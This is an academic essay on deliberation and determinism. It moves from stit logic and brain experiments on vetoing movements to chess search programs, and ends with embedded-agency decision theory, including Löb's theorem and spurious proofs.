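John Horty and Nuel Belnap make the idea of settling precise in *The Deliberative Stit* (1995), where "stit" is short for "sees to it that". They also use a tree with a single past and a branching future. A moment is a point in the tree, and a history is a complete path through it. An agent's choices at a moment divide the histories that pass through it into groups. When she chooses one group, she rules out the others, but she cannot pick out a single history within it.

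On a history *h* at a moment *m*, an agent deliberatively sees to it that A if and only if:

- A is true on every history in the group she chooses on *h*; and
- A is false on at least one history that passes through *m*.

The first clause means that her choice guarantees A. The second means that A was not already settled before she chose.

Suppose Ines is halfway across the road. She can go on or turn back, and will succeed at whichever she chooses. It may also start to rain, which she cannot influence. Four histories pass through this moment. Going on leaves h1 and h2 possible, and turning back leaves h3 and h4. The last two columns of the table apply to h1, on which she goes on and it rains.

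| Statement | h1: goes on, rain | h2: goes on, dry | h3: turns back, rain | h4: turns back, dry | Does she see to it on h1? | Without the second clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She reaches the far side | True | True | False | False | Yes | Yes |
| It rains | True | False | True | False | No | No |
| She leaves the road | True | True | True | True | No | Yes |

Ines sees to it that she reaches the far side, because going on guarantees it and she would not have reached it by turning back. She does not see to it that it rains, because going on does not guarantee rain. And she does not see to it that she leaves the road, because she will leave it whatever she chooses.

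Without the second clause, Ines would see to it that she leaves the road, and also that two and two make four, because both are true on every history in her chosen group. Logicians use this simpler operator too, and usually name it after Brian Chellas. With it, an agent sees to everything that follows from what she sees to. That doesn't hold for the deliberative operator, since Ines sees to it that she reaches the far side but not that she leaves the road, even though the first entails the second.

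The deliberative operator also defines refraining as seeing to it that one does not see to something. On h3, Ines refrains in this sense from reaching the far side. Turning back guarantees that she does not see to it that she reaches the far side, and this was not settled beforehand, because on h1 and h2 she does see to it.

Suppose determinism is true and h1 is the only history. Nothing true on h1 is false on another history, so the second clause always fails and Ines never sees to anything. Removing the clause gives an equally strange result, because everything true on h1 is true on every history in her group. She then sees to it that she reaches the far side and also that it rains.

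This agrees with Steward's conclusion but does not independently support it, because Horty and Belnap assume that the future branches. A compatibilist can keep their definition and interpret the histories as the outcomes of the options Ines is able to carry out if she chooses them, or of the options she believes she has, as in Rao and Georgeff's trees. On either interpretation, a deterministic world can contain several histories, and the second clause requires only that the result differ between some of them.

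The example also simplifies the crossing by putting the whole choice into one moment. If Ines goes on now, she may still turn back after the next step, so her present choice doesn't guarantee that she arrives. It may not even guarantee the next step, since she could stop with her foot in the air. How late she can stop is an empirical question, which experimenters have tried to answer.

### A duel with a prediction machine

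A slow electrical change in the brain, called the readiness potential, usually begins more than a second before a spontaneous movement. In a 1983 experiment, Benjamin Libet and colleagues found that it began about 550 milliseconds before participants moved, whereas participants reported that their intention to move arose only about 200 milliseconds before. Some people took this to show that the brain decides before the person does. If so, the movement might be bound to follow once the readiness potential begins.

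Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues (2015) tested this in *The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* by having people play a "duel" against a computer that monitored their brain activity. Schultze-Kraft's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Computer Interfaces for Cognitive Neuroscience and Advanced Mental State Assessment* (2016), describes the experiment in detail. The researchers recruited twelve people but dropped two whose readiness potentials were too weak for the computer to detect reliably. The other ten completed an average of 326 trials each.

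In each trial, a light turned green, and after two seconds the participant could press a pedal with her right foot whenever she liked. If the light turned red, she had to stop. She won if she pressed the pedal while the light was green and lost if she pressed it after the light turned red.

The game had three stages. In the first, the red light came on at random times. The researchers then trained a program to distinguish the brain activity just before a movement from the activity before a trial began. In the second stage, the program turned the light red whenever it detected a readiness potential, although the participants did not know this. In the third, they knew that the computer was trying to predict them, and the researchers asked them to be unpredictable. The percentages of trials that ended in each way were as follows:

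| How the trial ended | Random light | Prediction, participants unaware | Prediction, participants aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressed with no red light | 66.5 | 31.9 | 30.8 |
| Pressed after the red light | 1.2 | 19.5 | 22.8 |
| Began to move but did not press | 2.2 | 15.2 | 16.3 |
| No movement after the red light | 30.1 | 33.5 | 30.0 |

Electrodes on the calf showed that the muscles became active on average 316 milliseconds before the pedal went down. When the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before muscle activity, participants hardly ever moved. When it came on later than that, they could not avoid starting to move, but they could often stop before pressing the pedal. Once the movement was well under way, they usually completed it.

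In the trials where participants began to move but did not press the pedal, they *were pressing* it but never *pressed* it. These trials are laboratory versions of Ines turning back halfway across the road, on a scale of a few hundred milliseconds.

The trials with no movement at all are harder to interpret. The participant may have been preparing to move and stopped, or the computer may have raised a false alarm. Schultze-Kraft gives reason to think that some were real cancellations. In 40 per cent of trials in the later stages, the computer recorded its prediction without turning the light red. Many of these silent predictions came more than 200 milliseconds before the participant moved, so the computer could sometimes predict a movement early enough for the participant to cancel it.

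The researchers also looked for a drop in the strength of certain brain rhythms, which is another sign of preparation. A program trained to recognise this drop classified the unclear trials as movement preparation with 58.9 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Its accuracy was 50.5 per cent for the random red lights and about 65 per cent for trials in which the participant moved. This suggests that some of the unclear trials were cancellations, but the difference is too small to say how many.

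### What happens 200 milliseconds before a movement

The figure of 200 milliseconds may measure how late the light can come on, because a participant needs time to see the red light and stop what she is doing. Experiments with similar signals put this time at around 200 milliseconds. The movement itself might remain stoppable until just before the muscles receive their signal, which takes only about 25 to 30 milliseconds to travel from the brain to the calf. Schultze-Kraft also considers the possibility that the brain commits itself at 200 milliseconds, when Libet's participants reported their intentions. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

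The limit also differs between experiments. *Probing for Intentions: Why Clocks Do Not Provide the Only Measurement of Time* cites an earlier estimate by Matsuhashi and Hallett of about 130 milliseconds. The limit probably varies within a single experiment too. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface: Progress Beyond Communication and Control* warns that it may be impossible to tell in a single trial whether the point of no return has passed. It therefore advises against machines that speed up critical actions by responding to a predicted movement, since the person would lose the chance to reconsider.

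*Force monitoring reveals single trial dynamics of motor control in a stop signal task* reports a threshold at a later stage. Participants responded to a cue and sometimes had to stop, while sensors measured the force they applied. A small change in force did not always lead to a movement, but once the force had dropped below a certain level, the movement followed even if there was a stop signal. So there may be different points of no return for the brain's preparation, the first muscle activity and the completed movement.

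*Probing for intentions* (Gavenas, Schurger and Maoz, 2025) used the limit to study what people know about their own preparation. The researchers asked 24 students to press a key whenever they liked after about three seconds. If the students heard a tone, they were to stop and say whether they had been preparing to move. Earlier experimenters had found a readiness potential when people said they had been. Gavenas and colleagues suspected that those results included trials in which the person was already too close to moving to stop.

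They therefore set aside the trials in which a student pressed the key within 200 milliseconds of the tone. Among the 20 students whose readiness potentials they could analyse, the signal was then no stronger before a "yes" than before a "no". When they put these failures to stop back into the "yes" group, the signal again seemed stronger before a "yes". The early readiness potential therefore does not appear to mark the start of a conscious intention.

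This result does not independently confirm the 200-millisecond limit, because Gavenas and colleagues took the figure from the earlier work. They measured up to the key press, not to the first muscle activity, and the number of late presses in their own data seemed to fall only after about 250 milliseconds.

People seem unable to suppress the readiness potential even when they try. It had the same shape in all three stages of the duel, including the one in which participants were trying to be unpredictable. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, participants learned after each movement how large their readiness potential had been and tried to make it smaller, but the researchers found no evidence that they could. Participants therefore had some control over whether a movement went ahead, but no apparent control over the brain signal that usually comes before it.

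### Stopping in a deterministic world

The duel is good evidence against the domino theory of the readiness potential, because a person can usually still stop after the potential has begun if she gets a stop signal soon enough. Schultze-Kraft mentions an alternative theory that the early part of the potential is mostly random fluctuation. On this theory, the brain's activity drifts up and down, and a movement begins when it crosses a threshold. Researchers who average only the periods that ended in a movement would then see a gradual rise, even if nothing had committed the brain to moving when the rise began.

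None of this is evidence for or against determinism. The past could have fixed both when the red light came on and how the participant responded to it. The opposite result would not have established determinism either. If nobody had been able to stop after the readiness potential began, the movement would have been settled about a second in advance, but the readiness potential might still have had no determining cause.

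Testing incompatibilist leeway would require finding out whether a participant could either stop or go on after exactly the same past. The duel compares trials with different pasts, because the light turned red in some and stayed green in others. It shows that participants would have stopped if a signal had come early enough, which is the conditional ability that compatibilists accept.

Libet hoped that a conscious "veto" might leave room for free will even if the impulse to move began unconsciously, and he thought the veto might have no preceding brain process of its own. In the duel, the participants stopped because of a light, so the experiment could not show whether such a veto exists. Schultze-Kraft also thinks it reasonable to assume that earlier brain activity influences a decision to cancel a movement as much as a decision to make one.

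Steward could welcome the finding that the readiness potential doesn't settle whether a person moves. But if participants really are committed to moving about 200 milliseconds before they move, that is harder for her to explain. She could say that the action has already begun in the brain by then and that the agent settles the matter there. This is plausible, but then no measurement of when the muscles move can show whether an agent settles things as she acts.

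It is also unclear how much pedal presses have in common with decisions that people care about. *Consciousness, decision making, and volition* cites recent experiments in which the readiness potential seemed absent before more deliberate choices. Pressing a pedal at an arbitrary time is more like one of Ines's steps than her decision to cross. She may be unable to stop her foot once it is a fifth of a second from moving, but she can still turn back after putting it down.

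## A chess program comparing moves it will not make

Schultze-Kraft's team had to infer from electrode recordings what a participant was about to do. With a chess program, anyone who can read the code can find out which moves it considers and why it rejects them. Many of these programs use lookahead search, in which they represent and compare possible moves and their consequences. The search can be deterministic, in which case a program given the same position and number of steps will examine the same moves in the same order and play the same one.

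Suppose a program is comparing two moves, capturing a bishop and castling, and the opponent has two replies to each. The program estimates its chance of winning from each of the four resulting positions.

| Program's move | Opponent's reply | Estimated chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| Capture | Recapture | 0.60 |
| Capture | Retreat | 0.70 |
| Castle | Attack the king | 0.55 |
| Castle | Exchange queens | 0.90 |

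The program assumes that the opponent will pick whichever reply is worst for the program. Capturing the bishop is therefore worth 0.60 and castling is worth 0.55, so the program captures, even though castling could lead to the best position in the table.

At most one row of the table can come true, but the program needed estimates from the others to choose this way. If the attack on the king had left it with a 0.65 chance of winning, castling would have been worth 0.65 and the program would have castled. The estimate for a position that never occurs therefore helps explain why it captured. Not every estimate matters in this way, since raising the 0.90 to 0.95 would not have changed its choice, because the program does not expect the opponent to exchange queens.

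The program can reject a move without examining all of its consequences. If it has already valued capturing at 0.60, and then finds that the opponent can answer castling with an attack that leaves it worth only 0.55, it doesn't need to look at the exchange of queens. Programmers call this shortcut alpha-beta pruning. The program then never represents the exchange, even though it is a legal reply, much as it never occurred to the hiker that he could sit down and eat his lunch.

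### Could, as a step in a calculation

McCarthy (2005), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, argues that a program like this has a basic kind of free will. John McCarthy was one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, and he wanted a theory precise enough to program. His theory divides choosing into two parts. The first works out the available actions and their consequences, and the second picks the action with the preferred consequences and performs it. If Result(a, s) is the situation that follows when the agent does action a in situation s, then:

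Choose(a1, a2, s) = a1 if the agent prefers Result(a1, s) to Result(a2, s), and a2 otherwise

McCarthy's example is "greedy John", who always prefers to be richer. One action would leave him with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The Result function gives the outcome of each action but does not determine which one John takes, so by itself it describes a branching future. Adding the rule for Choose leaves only one course of events, in which John ends up with $2 million. A deterministic process can therefore use a non-deterministic theory as a tool without contradiction, because the branches are in the theory and not in the world.

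McCarthy points out that the situations an agent computes are only approximate, so the branches are not complete alternative worlds. The chess program's description of the board after castling includes the pieces but leaves out the weather and the spectators, which it doesn't need to compare the two moves.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, explains the word "could" in a similar way. A simple planning program first labels certain actions as available, then labels as reachable whatever those actions lead to, and whatever follows from that. If it has a route from San Jose to San Francisco and another from San Francisco to Berkeley, it labels Berkeley reachable, whether or not anyone ever drives there. Yudkowsky thinks that people's brains do something similar, and that a person who is planning experiences this label as the feeling of being able to do something.

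On this view, the labels indicate only what each action would lead to, so they are compatible with determinism. Determinism seems threatening because people take it to mean that every action but one is impossible, which appears to contradict the labels. Yudkowsky adds that a program cannot save effort by considering only the move it will make, because it has to compare moves to find out which one that is.

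The computer scientist Gary Drescher also defends choice in a deterministic world. His book *Good and Real* (2006) traces free choice to deterministic mechanisms, and his talk *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation* (2009) applies the term "choice machine" to people as well. A choice machine works out what would happen if it took each action and picks one according to how much it values the outcome. A situation-action machine instead follows rules such as "in situation X, do A". ArtsJournal quotes a comparison of this second kind of machine to someone who keeps a list of rules in her wallet and obeys whichever one applies, without knowing why.

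By this standard, McCarthy thinks animals almost never exercise free will. A blink protects the eye without comparing anything, but deciding whether to push through some bushes by weighing the advantages against the danger to one's eyes would count. He suggested testing apes with a lever that knocks a prize to the left or right. The prize then bounces off six baffles, each with two settings, and ends up with either the ape or a rival. The baffles have 64 arrangements, so an ape might memorise what to do in each. But if it practised on 32 and then managed the other 32 without trial and error, we could reasonably conclude that it was following the prize's path in its mind.

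Christopher Taylor and the philosopher Daniel Dennett use chess programs to make a different point about "could", that real indeterminism would add no worthwhile opportunities. The Information Philosopher's *Who's Afraid of Indeterminism?* quotes their comparison of a deterministic universe to a computer playing chess. The computer's "random" numbers come from a fixed formula and repeat when it restarts, but no ordinary person can tell them from truly random ones.

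Taylor and Dennett were responding partly to J. L. Austin, who described missing a very short putt and insisted that he could have holed it in exactly the same conditions. They think that holding the conditions fixed is the wrong way to test what someone could have done. A golfer who holes 19 out of 20 similar putts could have holed the one he missed, but a beginner who holes one in 20 probably couldn't have. Similarly, a chess program could have found a winning move it missed if it usually finds such moves in slightly different positions.

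For Taylor and Dennett, what an agent could do depends on how it performs across similar cases. This is a good account of skill, but the sense that matters for deliberation is McCarthy and Yudkowsky's, in which what an agent could do depends on how it arrives at a particular choice. A program that looks up its moves in a table may play differently in slightly different positions without ever considering an alternative. Another program may consider castling carefully and still reject it after every small change to the board.

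### Whether the laptop's move is already determined

In *Princeton seminars on physics and philosophy*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2024) asks whether the future of a laptop about to make a chess move is open or the move is already determined. He answers that the question is badly posed. The move is already determined in the sense that the laptop's state and the position on the board allow only one result, but it is undetermined in the sense that the laptop has not yet done the calculation that will determine it.

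Even if the move is already determined, the laptop has to examine alternatives, because it would not make the move otherwise. Rovelli argues that dependence is transitive. The move depends on the search, and the search depends on the earlier state of the machine, so it is correct to trace the move to either. He thinks people see a contradiction here only because they imagine deciding as something outside the normal course of nature.

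Rovelli applies the same reasoning to people, although he thinks they are probably not deterministic, if only because of quantum physics. To deliberate is to consider several futures, and from the deliberator's perspective the future really is open. He thinks that people who call the future open mean that what happens depends on them, not just that they don't know what will happen, since a fixed future could also be unknown. This fills a gap in the ignorance accounts of freedom, because what Tamsin does, unlike what her friend orders, depends on her own unfinished deliberation.

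An incompatibilist could accept nearly all of this, including that a determined choice can depend on deliberation, and still point out that the laptop had only one possible move given its past. When Rovelli calls the future "open", he is describing how the agent's reasoning is organised and what depends on that reasoning. This is enough to explain why deliberating is worthwhile in a deterministic world, but it will not satisfy Steward, who thinks an agent has to settle something the past actually left undecided.

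Rovelli finds a further source of openness in the work of Jenann Ismael, who calls it "interference". What an agent knows affects what she does, so telling her a prediction can make the prediction false. For example, a chess program with two possible moves could read a forecast of its next move and then play the other, castling if the forecast is "capture" and capturing if it is "castle". Nobody can give this program a correct forecast, even though it is deterministic.

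A program can defy a forecast of its own move without paradox, because knowledge is physical. A program that has read "capture" is in a different state from one that has read "castle", so reading a forecast changes the program it describes. Rovelli infers that an agent who can defy predictions must have incomplete knowledge, and therefore that a deliberating agent cannot predict the future from what it knows.

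That conclusion is too broad. An observer who keeps her forecast to herself can predict the contrary program perfectly. An ordinary chess program does not defy predictions at all. If someone typed in the correct forecast that it would capture the bishop, it would run its search as usual and do so. Interference therefore limits what one can tell certain agents about their own choices, and agents can deliberate without being subject to that limit. Seth Lloyd argues more generally that deciders cannot predict their own decisions, because of how long the calculation would take.

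Rovelli also tries to explain why agents treat the future as open but not the past. The basic laws of mechanics do not single out a direction of time. However, remembering, calculating and deliberating all give off heat, so they run only in the direction of increasing entropy. (Entropy roughly measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with how something looks on a large scale.) At thermal equilibrium, neither a brain nor a laptop could work anything out. This may well explain why people deliberate about tomorrow and not about yesterday. But a burning candle also increases entropy, and the laptop still differs from the candle because it compares alternatives.

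### When to stop searching

A chess program can always look further ahead, but it has limited time. Around 1990 Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald worked out how a program could decide whether further search is worth the time. Their basic idea is that a calculation has value only if it might change what the program does.

In the position above, capturing is worth 0.60 and castling 0.55. Suppose the program could examine castling more deeply, and that it is equally likely to find that castling is worth 0.75 or 0.35. If it finds 0.75, it will castle. If it finds 0.35, it will capture, which is still worth 0.60. The average result is:

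(0.5 × 0.75) + (0.5 × 0.60) = 0.675

Capturing immediately would give the program 0.60, so the search is worth 0.075. Now suppose the search could only reveal that castling is worth 0.58 or 0.52. The program would capture in either case, so the search is worth nothing. The program starts with the same estimates in both examples, which differ only in how much the search might change them.

Examining the better move can also be useful. If capturing might turn out to be worth either 0.70 or 0.50, again with equal chances, the program would switch to castling after the bad result. Its average would be 0.625, so this search is worth 0.025. In each case the program also has to subtract the amount by which the time spent searching reduces its chance of winning. If the deeper look at castling reduced that chance by 0.02, it would still be worth 0.055. If the reduction were 0.10, the program should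 capture at once.

A choice can also be open in the sense that further search could change it. When further search can only show 0.58 or 0.52, castling is still legal, and the program still represents it and has not finished examining it. But no result it could get would change its move, so for practical purposes the program's choice is settled. This openness comes in degrees, and a risky move that looks slightly worse than the current best can be more open than a safe move that looks nearly as good.

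A deeper search of a given position has a fixed result, so the probability of one half that the program gives each possible result reflects only that it has not yet done the search. The example also bears on Spohn's claim that act credences have no use in making a decision. If the search is equally likely to show 0.75 or 0.35, the program is 50 per cent likely to castle after searching, and the search is worth doing because of that chance of changing the move. Spohn could reply that the program needs probabilities only for the results of the search, and that the probability of castling is a by-product. He could also treat the decision to search as separate from the decision about the move. Still, the example shows that a forecast of one's own choice can carry information relevant to how long one should deliberate.

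Russell and Wefald recognised a weakness in their method. It evaluates each piece of search as if it were the last before the program has to move. Suppose the first look at castling can show only 0.58 or 0.52, but after a result of 0.58 a second look could show 0.80 or 0.36. The first look appears worthless by itself. But a program that planned to continue after a result of 0.58 would average 0.65, so the two searches together are worth 0.05. Even so, an Othello program that Russell and Wefald built on their principle soundly beat a standard alpha-beta program while examining significantly fewer positions.

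### Planets, thermostats and a list of options

Suppose the chess program controls a robot arm, and someone has glued its rook to the board. The program evaluates castling like any other move, but it cannot castle. It may also fail to evaluate a good sacrifice that the arm could easily have played. So evaluating an option is neither sufficient for being able to take it nor always necessary.

One can repair the account by adding that the program would make the move if its search rated that move highest. This is Pereboom's efficacy condition, applied to the facts instead of the agent's beliefs. Castling meets the condition if the rook is loose, but not if it is glued down. The repaired account still does not supply the leeway that incompatibilists want, but it doesn't have to, because Yudkowsky thinks possibility is part of someone's picture of the world, like the probability that a coin that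 has already landed is heads up.

Some of Yudkowsky's readers objected that his explanation is circular, because "reachable" simply means "possible to reach". He answered that one could replace the word with a nonsense word, since the program assigns the label by a mechanical rule and needs no concept of possibility. This answers part of the objection, but the rule still depends on working out what would follow from each action, and a deterministic procedure will select only one. *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* asks what "would happen" if it selected another. The question looks easy in chess because the rules specify the position after every legal move, but it is much harder for an agent that can prove things about its own action.

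In 2009 Anna Salamon, who was working on decision theory with Yudkowsky, asked why anyone should build agents that compare options. She defined a "could/should agent" as one that has a list of actions and an expected payoff for each, and performs the action with the highest payoff. A deterministic agent passes through a single sequence of physical states. We describe some of these states as examining alternatives, but it isn't clear why a machine that goes through them should do better than one built some other way. People tend to find the design obviously useful because they picture an agent with several real options that thinks hard and takes the best. An agent with a made-up list of actions and arbitrary payoffs would also meet Salamon's definition, and it would do badly.

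A participant in the discussion that followed said he could not see what the definition excluded. He argued that a planet could go to many places and "should" obey the law of gravitation, which it does. One can describe a thermostat the same way. It could turn the heating on or off, it prefers the room to be at 20 degrees, and it picks whichever option brings that about.

Another participant answered that telling an agent from a planet requires looking at how each works inside, because an agent evaluates several possible outputs before producing one and nothing in a planet does that. Vladimir Nesov doubted that this gave a precise boundary. He thought an agent was one kind of jumble of wires, amounting to a compressed version of a table listing the right response to every situation. He distrusted any theory in which people have preferences but trees and rocks do not, unless there was a rigorous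 reason for the difference.

But Nesov did not accept the argument about the planet. Physicists can describe the same orbit as maximising or minimising many different quantities, and nothing singles out one of them as the planet's preference. He added that a planet that wanted to be a whale would still follow its orbit, because it could not do otherwise. So one cannot infer an object's preference from what it does.

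Nesov is right that behaviour alone does not distinguish agents from other mechanisms. McCarthy makes the same point with two programs that play noughts and crosses identically. One compares the consequences of its moves, and the other looks up each position in a table. Only the first has the simple kind of free will McCarthy describes.

A reasonable test of what is going on inside a machine is to change the value it assigns to a rejected option and see whether it acts differently. Changing 0.55 to 0.65 makes the chess program castle. An ordinary thermostat that has turned the heating on contains no estimate of how warm the room would be with the heating off, so it has no such value to change. One could turn the dial, but the dial does not describe either outcome. Some newer heating controllers do predict the temperature under several schedules and choose between them. They would pass the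 test, which seems right.

The test is easy to pass. Passing it does not show that the controller has preferences in the sense Nesov was looking for, or that anyone could blame it for a cold room. McCarthy also thought praise and blame required more than his theory provided. But the test does identify a real difference between mechanisms, and the planet fails it.

Salamon partly answered her question by pointing out that agents have limited computing power. A designer with no such limit could work out the best response to every situation beforehand and store it. This is practical for noughts and crosses, which has a few thousand positions, but not for chess, which has around 10^44. A program that searches during a game can concentrate on the current position. This explains why comparing options is useful without assuming that more than one of them is metaphysically open. It also implies that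 comparing options is sometimes a waste of time. McCarthy mentions that Ken Thompson built tables for chess endings with five or fewer pieces, and other programmers have since extended such tables to seven. A machine using these tables can play those endings perfectly without considering any alternatives.

### Chess without a search tree

McCarthy conjectured that every successful chess program would have to compare consequences, because nobody could store a table for the whole game. He did not discuss whether a neural network might compress much of such a table. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a network with 270 million parameters on positions from 10 million games. Stockfish, a strong program that searches, had evaluated the positions and moves. The network plays without building a tree of moves and replies, and it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895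 in fast online games against people.

This is only a partial counterexample to McCarthy. The strongest version of the network estimated the chance of winning for each legal move and played the move with the highest estimate, so it still compared moves it would not make, although it did not generate the positions they would lead to. McCarthy had described a variant of his theory in which the agent has preferences between the actions themselves. He doubted that it was useful because he could not see how to represent such preferences except through the resulting situations. The network avoids this difficulty by learning from a program that had already examined the results. Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version to predict Stockfish's move directly from the position. It played less well, but it did not have to evaluate each move separately.

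The network played without a search tree and received only the current position, so it had no record of which plan it had been following. When it rated several moves as almost certain to win, it could switch between plans and fail to finish the game. An intention, in Bratman's sense, would have kept it to one plan. The researchers instead handled some of these cases by letting Stockfish choose among the network's top moves.

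A network may also look ahead without being designed to. Also in 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues tested the network from Leela Chess Zero without the search that the program normally combines with it. They gave the network puzzles and altered its internal activity one square at a time. Altering the activity on squares that would matter only later in the best line of play had an unusually large effect on the network's immediate choice of move. They also trained a simple program to identify the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal activity, and it did so with 92 per cent accuracy.

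This is similar to changing a figure in the search table and seeing the program play differently, so it is good evidence that the network uses information about later moves. It is weaker evidence that the network compares options, because the later moves were mainly part of the line the network preferred, and a player can foresee where one move leads without considering any other. In a 2025 follow-up, Diogo Cruz found that the network processed information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and he reported evidence that it considered more than one line of play. The results varied greatly between positions. Puzzles also tend to have a single forced solution, so they may reveal little about what the network does in a quiet position with many reasonable moves.

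### Acting for a reason without deliberating

People can also play chess with hardly any search. Suppose Mira, a strong player, has eight seconds left on her clock and captures an undefended bishop as soon as she sees it, without considering any other move. McCarthy would say that practice has replaced the comparison of consequences with an immediate response, so she is not exercising free will in his sense. Yet she captures the bishop for a reason. She could answer Anscombe's question "Why?" by saying that it was undefended.

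Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder argued in 2012 that some actions must be like this. Deliberating is itself something people do voluntarily and for reasons. With more time, Mira might start thinking about castling because her king looked exposed. If she could act for a reason only by deliberating first, she would have to deliberate about whether to think about castling, and before that about whether to deliberate about it, and so on without end. To think about castling because her king looks exposed, she must be able to respond to reasons directly, through a process that is neither deliberate nor voluntary.

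One could try to avoid the regress by weakening the requirement. Perhaps Mira acts for a reason because she deliberated about similar positions in the past, or because she would give that reason if she stopped to think. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that these versions face the same problem. Her past deliberation also consisted of steps she took for reasons. And if she would cite the undefended bishop when she stopped to think, she would presumably be reporting a reason she already had. If people respond to reasons without deliberating when they take the steps of deliberation, there is little cause to deny that they do so when they brake for a cat or answer a greeting.

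Programs that search face a version of the same regress. Working out the value of a calculation is itself a calculation that takes time. If Russell and Wefald's program had to work out whether each calculation was worth doing, including the calculations of worth, it would never examine a position. At some level it has to follow a fixed rule without comparing the rule to alternatives. In both cases, comparing options depends on something that does not compare options. The parallel is not exact, because Arpaly and Schroeder are concerned with what it takes to act for a reason, and nobody has to claim that the program's rule responds to reasons.

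McCarthy's theory therefore describes one way of choosing, not action in general. Arpaly and Schroeder consider deliberation valuable but only sometimes necessary. Salamon's point about limited computing power suggests that it helps when people have time and face an unfamiliar situation for which they have no trained response. If Mira had ten minutes left, a closer look at castling might be worth 0.075 to her, as it was to the program. With eight seconds left, the lost time would probably outweigh that gain, so she does better to take the bishop.

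## An agent that can prove what it will do

If a chess program always does something other than what it is told it will do, no forecast given to it can be correct. Askell (2019), in *Does deliberation limit prediction?*, describes a human version. Researchers have a machine that predicts what people will do next with 99 per cent accuracy, provided they don't see the prediction. One subject, Bob, rebels against predictions. If he reads that he is at least 50 per cent likely to do something, he doesn't do it, and if he reads a lower figure, he does. The researchers ask the machine what Bob will do once he has read its answer.

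Three assumptions conflict here:

- **Prediction:** some process accurately predicts the outcome of every process.
- **Rebellion:** some process, when given a prediction of its behaviour, always does something else.
- **Co-implementation:** the rebellious process can run on the output of the predicting one.

The halting problem in computer science has the same structure. There, people give up Prediction and conclude that no program can work out, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop on that input. When a time traveller sets out to kill his grandfather, people usually give up Rebellion and conclude that he would somehow fail.

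Rebellion is hard to give up in Bob's case because his rule is so easy to follow. It would also be odd if the machine broke down every time someone tried the experiment. Askell therefore suggests giving up Prediction, and doubts that this is much of a worry, since the forecast fails only where it affects what is being forecast. Rebellion is easier to doubt if Bob is his own predictor. If, after forming an intention and before acting on it, he cannot help foreseeing what he will do, he can never defy his own forecast.

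*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) defines a correct public forecast as a number p such that the event has probability p once people have read the forecast. No forecast is correct for Bob, because he is certain to act if the forecast is below 0.5 and certain not to if it is 0.5 or higher. For someone who acts with probability 1 − p, the forecast 0.5 is correct. For a conformist, who does whatever is more likely according to the forecast, 0 and 1 are both correct, so whoever picks the forecast also determines what she does. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, note that the conformist has some control too, since her pattern of responses determines which forecasts can be correct.

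### Five dollars or ten

Now suppose the predictor and the agent are the same program. Demski and Garrabrant discuss a program that must take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It has access to its own source code and that of its "universe", a second program that pays out whatever the first one takes. Since the first program values only money, it should obviously take the ten.

However, if the program can work out from its code that it will take 10, it is unclear how it should evaluate taking 5. The usual formula for conditional probability divides by the probability of taking 5, which is zero.

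The agent could instead search for proofs of statements of the form "if I take 5, I get x, and if I take 10, I get y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. It takes 5 if it finds such a proof with x greater than y, and takes 10 if the search ends without one. If the agent searches for long enough, it always takes 5, although one would expect the search to fail.

The explanation depends partly on how logicians use "if". In a formal proof, "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So if the program doesn't take 10, the statements "if I take 10, I get 0" and "if I take 10, I get 5" are both true.

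It also depends on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers, which can also express facts about programs and proofs by coding them as numbers. Löb showed that if such a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can prove P itself. With □ for "there is a proof that", the theorem is:

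□(□P → P) → □P

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true" only when it can also prove P. This may be surprising, since the statement only expresses confidence in the system's own proofs. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case where P is a contradiction. The statement then amounts to "there is no proof of P", which means the system is consistent, and a system that proves this also proves the contradiction.

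The proof of Löb's theorem uses a sentence L that means "if there is a proof of L, then P". Suppose there is a proof of L. The system can then prove that this proof exists, and combining that with L gives a proof of P. By assumption, the system proves "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", so P follows. This reasoning shows that if there is a proof of L, then P. That is what L states, so the reasoning is a proof of L. Since L has a proof, P follows.

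To apply this to the program, let S be the statement "if I take 5, I get 5, and if I take 10, I get 0".

1. Suppose there is a proof of S.
2. The program will find it, or find another proof that favours 5, and take 5.
3. The universe then pays 5, so the first half of S is true.
4. The program does not take 10, so the second half is true because its condition is false.
5. Therefore, if there is a proof of S, S is true.
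6. Steps 1 to 5 use only the code of the two programs, so the system can carry them out itself.
7. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove S. The program finds a proof and takes 5.

Every statement in this argument, including S, is correct. Demski and Garrabrant call it a spurious proof, since taking 10 looks bad only because the program doesn't take it. A longer search doesn't correct the error, because it can only help the program find the proof.

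Unlike Tereza's expectations about where she would go, which undermined themselves, this program's conclusion supports itself. *Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) generalises the danger to any policy that can establish that a claim would be correct if the policy accepted it. The case is also awkward for Velleman's view that a decision is a belief that makes itself true. The program's conclusion comes true because the program reaches it, but that is no reason to reach it when a different conclusion would have brought in twice as much money.

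### Search order and proof length

Step 2 assumes that the program searches long enough to find a proof of S if there is one. A program that gave up sooner would take the 10 by default. The program doesn't need unlimited time, though, because Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved a version of Löb's theorem for reasoners with limited resources. Critch assumed that the system can check a proof using another proof whose length grows in proportion to the length of the first. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) shows that it is enough for the second proof's length to grow no faster than a polynomial in the first's, such as its square or cube.

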